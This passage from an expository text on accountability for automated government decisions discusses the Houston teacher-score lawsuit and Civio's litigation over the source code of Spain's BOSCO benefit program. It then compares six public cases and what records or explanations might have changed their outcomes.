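Their union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* of May 2017, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas rejected several of their claims but let them go to trial on the claim that the district had denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes a person's job. The judge noted that a score could be wrong for many reasons, "ranging from data-entry mistakes to glitches" in the code. A teacher who could not check her score could not show that any of these errors had affected it.

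The scores also depended on one another. The judge was troubled that one teacher's wrong score could alter every other teacher's, and that the district would not promptly correct a mistake even after finding it, because a correction meant rerunning the whole analysis. In a much simplified version of the scoring, suppose a teacher's score is her students' gain minus the average gain of three teachers, and somebody has entered Teacher A's gain as 10 instead of 4.

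| Teacher | Gain as entered | Score | True gain | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +3 | 4 | −1 |
| B | 6 | −1 | 6 | +1 |
| C | 5 | −2 | 5 | 0 |

Teacher B falls below average because of an error in Teacher A's data. An explanation of B's score would cite her students' gain of 6, which is correct, and the district average of 7, which looks correct but includes the error. She could check every student on her own list and find nothing wrong. Only someone with all the data and the method could trace the error.

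The court did not order the company to reveal its method. The judge suggested that if a public body bases such decisions on secret algorithms, the remedy is to end the policy and keep the trade secret protected. The settlement later in 2017 had roughly that result. The district agreed to restrict its use of the scores, set up a panel with teachers to advise on appraisal, and paid $237,000 towards the union's costs, according to the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the national union.

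The teachers won protection from the scores without ever learning whether their own were right. That is an incomplete victory for a teacher who had already left because of a low rating. But the case sensibly put the burden on the district, which had chosen a supplier that would not let it check the results and had to stop using the scores.

### The source code of BOSCO

Spain gives poorer households an electricity discount called the *bono social*. Energy companies check applications with BOSCO, a program owned by the responsible ministry. BOSCO applies rules from a decree and doesn't learn from data. Its replies to applicants contained no reasons, and the energy companies that ran the checks had not written the rules.

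Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, received dozens of calls from people whom the program had wrongly turned down. In September 2018 it asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, its source code and anything else that would show how it worked. The ministry did not reply. In February 2019 the national transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property law.

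The ministry handed over a functional analysis, which sets out what the program does and how, and a list of test cases, which describes the situations an applicant could be in and the program's response to each. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) recounts how the organization worked out from the documents alone that BOSCO was rejecting eligible people. In court, Civio cited two errors: the program refused the discount to widows, and it asked large families for a consent that the law did not require.

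A design record had therefore revealed a fault that no applicant could have found from her own refusal. The functional analysis was only a partial design record, because it described the rules but not the reasons for them. It was enough because an outsider could compare the rules with the decree. That comparison would not work for a system that predicts fraud, because no decree sets the correct answer.

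The government then cited the documents as a reason not to release the code. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025* (2025), the Spanish Supreme Court's judgment, summarises the earlier rulings. The first court held in 2021 that the documents already showed how the program worked and whether it worked correctly. It added that an administrative body made the decision and BOSCO only helped, so an applicant could always appeal. The next court agreed in 2024 and accepted a ministry expert's warning that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses, steal personal data, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

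The first court's reasoning has some merit, since the documents had proved useful. But a specification describes what programmers were supposed to build. If a programmer mistyped an income limit, the functional analysis would contain the right figure and the program would still apply the wrong one. The test cases would catch the mistake only if one of them involved an income between the two figures.

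On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for Civio. It held that access to public information is a constitutional right, and that when a program decides on social rights, people may need its source code to check that it follows the law. According to Civio (2025), the court considered that BOSCO decides automatically and gives no reasons, that one mistake in it has a "multiplier effect" that a clerk's slip does not, and that no independent authority supervises such programs. The judges accepted that disclosure can carry security risks but found that the lower courts had not weighed them against the public interest in this case. They also agreed that anyone can read the code without seeing any applicant's data.

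The ruling lets a foundation with no claim of its own examine the whole program. This goes further than the European rights to explanation, which cover how a person's own data led to a result.

Civio still had no code at the end of 2025, and its *Management Report 2025* lists enforcing the judgment among its goals for 2026. The delay also matters because Civio asked for the version in use in 2018. If the ministry has changed the program since and delivers only the current version, nobody can use it to check a refusal from 2018. A published hash of each version, the simple commitment described earlier, would let Civio confirm which one it had received.

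### What would have changed the outcome

The people who handled individual cases mostly had less information than those who investigated later.

| Case | What people had when the case was decided | What they lacked | What settled the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | The file and a flag | Reasons for the flag | Stored nationality data and a parliamentary inquiry |
| Robodebt | A rule anyone could follow | The legal advice against it | A concession in court, then government emails and briefs |
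| Apple Card | A credit limit | Reasons, and data on other applicants | The regulator's analysis of the bank's data |
| Smart Check | A label to check | Error rates by group | The city's pilot |
| Houston | Score reports and student lists | The method and everyone's data | A settlement, with no scores verified |
| BOSCO | A refusal | Reasons, and the program's rules | The specification for two errors; the code may reveal others |

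Explanations would have helped most in the Dutch and Apple Card cases, where someone was already reviewing a single file or answering a single customer without knowing the reasons for the decision. Dutch reviewers could have used those reasons to dismiss some flags, and parents could have used them to answer the accusation. Apple Card customers would mainly have gained an understanding of their credit limits, since most of the limits were not errors under the bank's policy.

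An individual explanation would also have helped somewhat with BOSCO. A widow who read "not eligible: widow's pension" could have appealed, but she might equally have believed it, since few people know the decree. The specification let one well-informed reader find the error on behalf of every widow in the country, which is the best argument these cases offer for publishing design records.

Documents alone were not enough in the Houston and Smart Check cases. Even a perfect written account of the scoring method would not have shown Teacher B the typing error in Teacher A's data, and no description of Smart Check's 15 inputs would have revealed how it treated women in practice. Someone had to run the system on many people, or at least analyse its results for them. The New York regulator could do this because it had legal power over the bank, and Amsterdam could because it owned the system.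 The Houston district had neither the method nor a contract that gave it access.

Robodebt is a hard case for relying on either explanations or design records. The rule was simple, tribunal members had rejected it repeatedly, and lawyers had advised against it in writing. The people who could have stopped the scheme had enough information to do so, or could have got it by asking. They had an incentive not to ask, because the scheme was supposed to save money. The Commission later wrote of "the unreality of its projected savings". Dutch parents faced a similar obstacle when the country's highest administrative court sided with the tax service.

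In both countries, records still made it possible to assign responsibility and pay compensation, and in Australia they led to more compensation years after the first settlement. That is valuable to the people who receive it, but much less than having an overseer notice a wrong decision and change it before the letter goes out.

Amsterdam differed in that the officials who saw the bad results could also end the project, and had said in advance that they might. They also acted early, and warnings become harder to accept the longer a system runs. The pilot lasted a few months, whereas Robodebt ran for more than four years, and stopping it meant admitting that the government had taken money unlawfully from hundreds of thousands of people.

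### Cases that never come to light

Scandals are a selected sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often automated decisions go wrong or how often overseers prevent errors. When an officer clears a wrongly flagged claimant, no inquiry follows. The Apple Card is the one case of the six where an investigation found no unlawful bias, and it was investigated only because a well-known person complained to a large audience.

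Selection also distorts how valuable records appear. If there were 100 faulty systems with good records and 100 equally faulty ones with poor records, and outsiders exposed 10 of the first group and 2 of the second, then 10 of the 12 known scandals would involve good records. A reader who saw only those 12 might wrongly conclude that keeping records leads to scandal, or that the evidence usually survives, because the 98 badly documented systems that nobody exposed would be missing from the count.

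Access to records can also depend on luck. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, describes how reporters learned about a welfare fraud model in Rotterdam after city officials accidentally sent them key information. Most municipalities that journalists approach disclose less.
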